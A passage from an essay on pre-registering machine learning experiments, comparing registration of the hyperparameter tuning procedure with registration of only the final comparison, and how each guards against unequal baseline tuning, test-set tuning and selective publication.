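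There is some evidence against that fear. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes a study in which 353 researchers compared 29 registered reports with 57 ordinary papers on similar topics in psychology and neuroscience. They rated the registered reports' methods as more rigorous and found no difference in novelty or creativity. But the comparison provides little evidence about ideas that nobody pursued because of the paperwork, since it covered only registered reports that somebody chose to write.

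*Position* (2024), a paper on empirical research in machine learning, argues that most work in the field is exploratory but that researchers present it as confirmatory. They try out variants of a new method, then run a statistical test on the winner as if they had planned the comparison. A student who writes "I tried six versions of my layer, and the last one looks promising" does not need to pre-register her experiment, but she does if she claims that her layer beats the plain ResNet.

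One reply to the objection is to register the procedure and leave the values open. Bell and Kampman suggest that a researcher could state the range of each hyperparameter, or the tuning algorithm, before she starts. The student might register the following plan:

1. Run 20 random trials of the new layer and 20 of the plain ResNet, with the learning rate, weight decay and momentum drawn from stated ranges.
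2. If the best learning rate for either network is at the edge of its range, extend that range tenfold in that direction and run ten more trials of both networks.
3. Pick each network's best configuration by its validation score.
4. Retrain both winners with ten new seeds and report the average test scores.

She does not need to know beforehand which learning rate will work best. As the second step shows, a plan can also include reactions to results, as long as she writes the rule in advance. An experienced tuner would often do better than such a rule by looking at the curves, but a rule that anyone can follow also makes the search repeatable.

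Hand-tuning is harder to register because researchers cannot write down in advance how they will react to every training curve. They can register limits, such as 15 hand-tuned trials per method, a log of every run and a date for stopping. Readers would then at least know the number of trials.

The other reply is to let the researcher explore freely and register only the final comparison. Part B of the form by Hofman and colleagues does roughly this. By then the student has chosen her configuration. She writes down the two networks' settings, the test set, the metric and the number of seeds, then tests the networks once. Van Miltenburg and colleagues recommend collecting a new test set for this comparison where possible.

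New data would also solve a problem of timing. Medical researchers register a trial before the first patient receives treatment. Søgaard and colleagues point out that language research has no such clear moment, because researchers mostly reuse public datasets. If researchers had to register before anyone had seen the data, each dataset would support only one study. A student who registers a test on CIFAR-10 has already learned from other people's results on the same images.

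Their own proposal is to require registration only where a false finding could do serious harm, such as in legal or medical systems. They also consider requiring it for training very large language models, which other researchers cannot easily repeat. Elsewhere, they argue, language researchers work fast and publish openly, so others soon correct mistakes. Metric learning fits this argument poorly, because weak baseline scores went uncorrected there for years.

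### What registration prevents

The two replies protect against different parts of the problem. The table covers the four ways hand-tuning can mislead, assuming the researcher follows her plan.

| Problem | Registering the tuning procedure | Registering only the final comparison |
|--|--|--|
| She reports the winner's tuned score | Prevented if the plan names a separate test set | Prevented if the comparison uses a separate test set |
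| She tunes the baseline less | Prevented if the plan gives both methods equal trials and suitable ranges | Not prevented |
| She tunes on the test set | Prevented from the registration date onwards | Prevented from the registration date onwards |
| She picks the wrong configuration | Less likely if the plan includes repeated validation | Not prevented |

Registering only the final comparison takes little work and doesn't restrict exploration, but it doesn't prevent unequal tuning, the problem with the strongest evidence of harm. The student could register her tuned layer and an under-tuned ResNet, test each once, and report a lead that comes from the difference in tuning. The form by Hofman and colleagues has the same gap, because its field for baselines covers which methods she will compare but not how much she will tune them. One extra line for the number of trials each method received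 would help readers a great deal.

Registering the procedure covers that gap, and the AlgoPerf organisers enforced something similar for entrants who submitted a search space. Registration does not remove the head start that the researcher's own method gets from earlier exploration. The best available remedy for this head start is Vaccaro's question about piloting, which depends on an honest answer.

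Neither version stops a researcher from registering many plans and publishing only the successes. If she registers 20 separate comparisons between equally good methods and tests each at the 5% level, she has a 64% chance of getting at least one significant result to publish. Van Miltenburg and colleagues acknowledge that a dishonest researcher could also run a study first and register it afterwards. Registered reports make selective publication harder, since a journal that has accepted a plan expects the results, but the missing paper from the 2020 workshop shows that an accepted proposal can still fail to produce a paper.

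Registered reports also make it easier to get baselines tuned properly. A reviewer who sees "settings from the original paper" in a Stage 1 plan can ask for proper tuning before anyone has spent money on the experiment. The researcher has less reason to resist because her paper will appear even if the old method wins, whereas a well-tuned baseline can keep an ordinary paper from being published.
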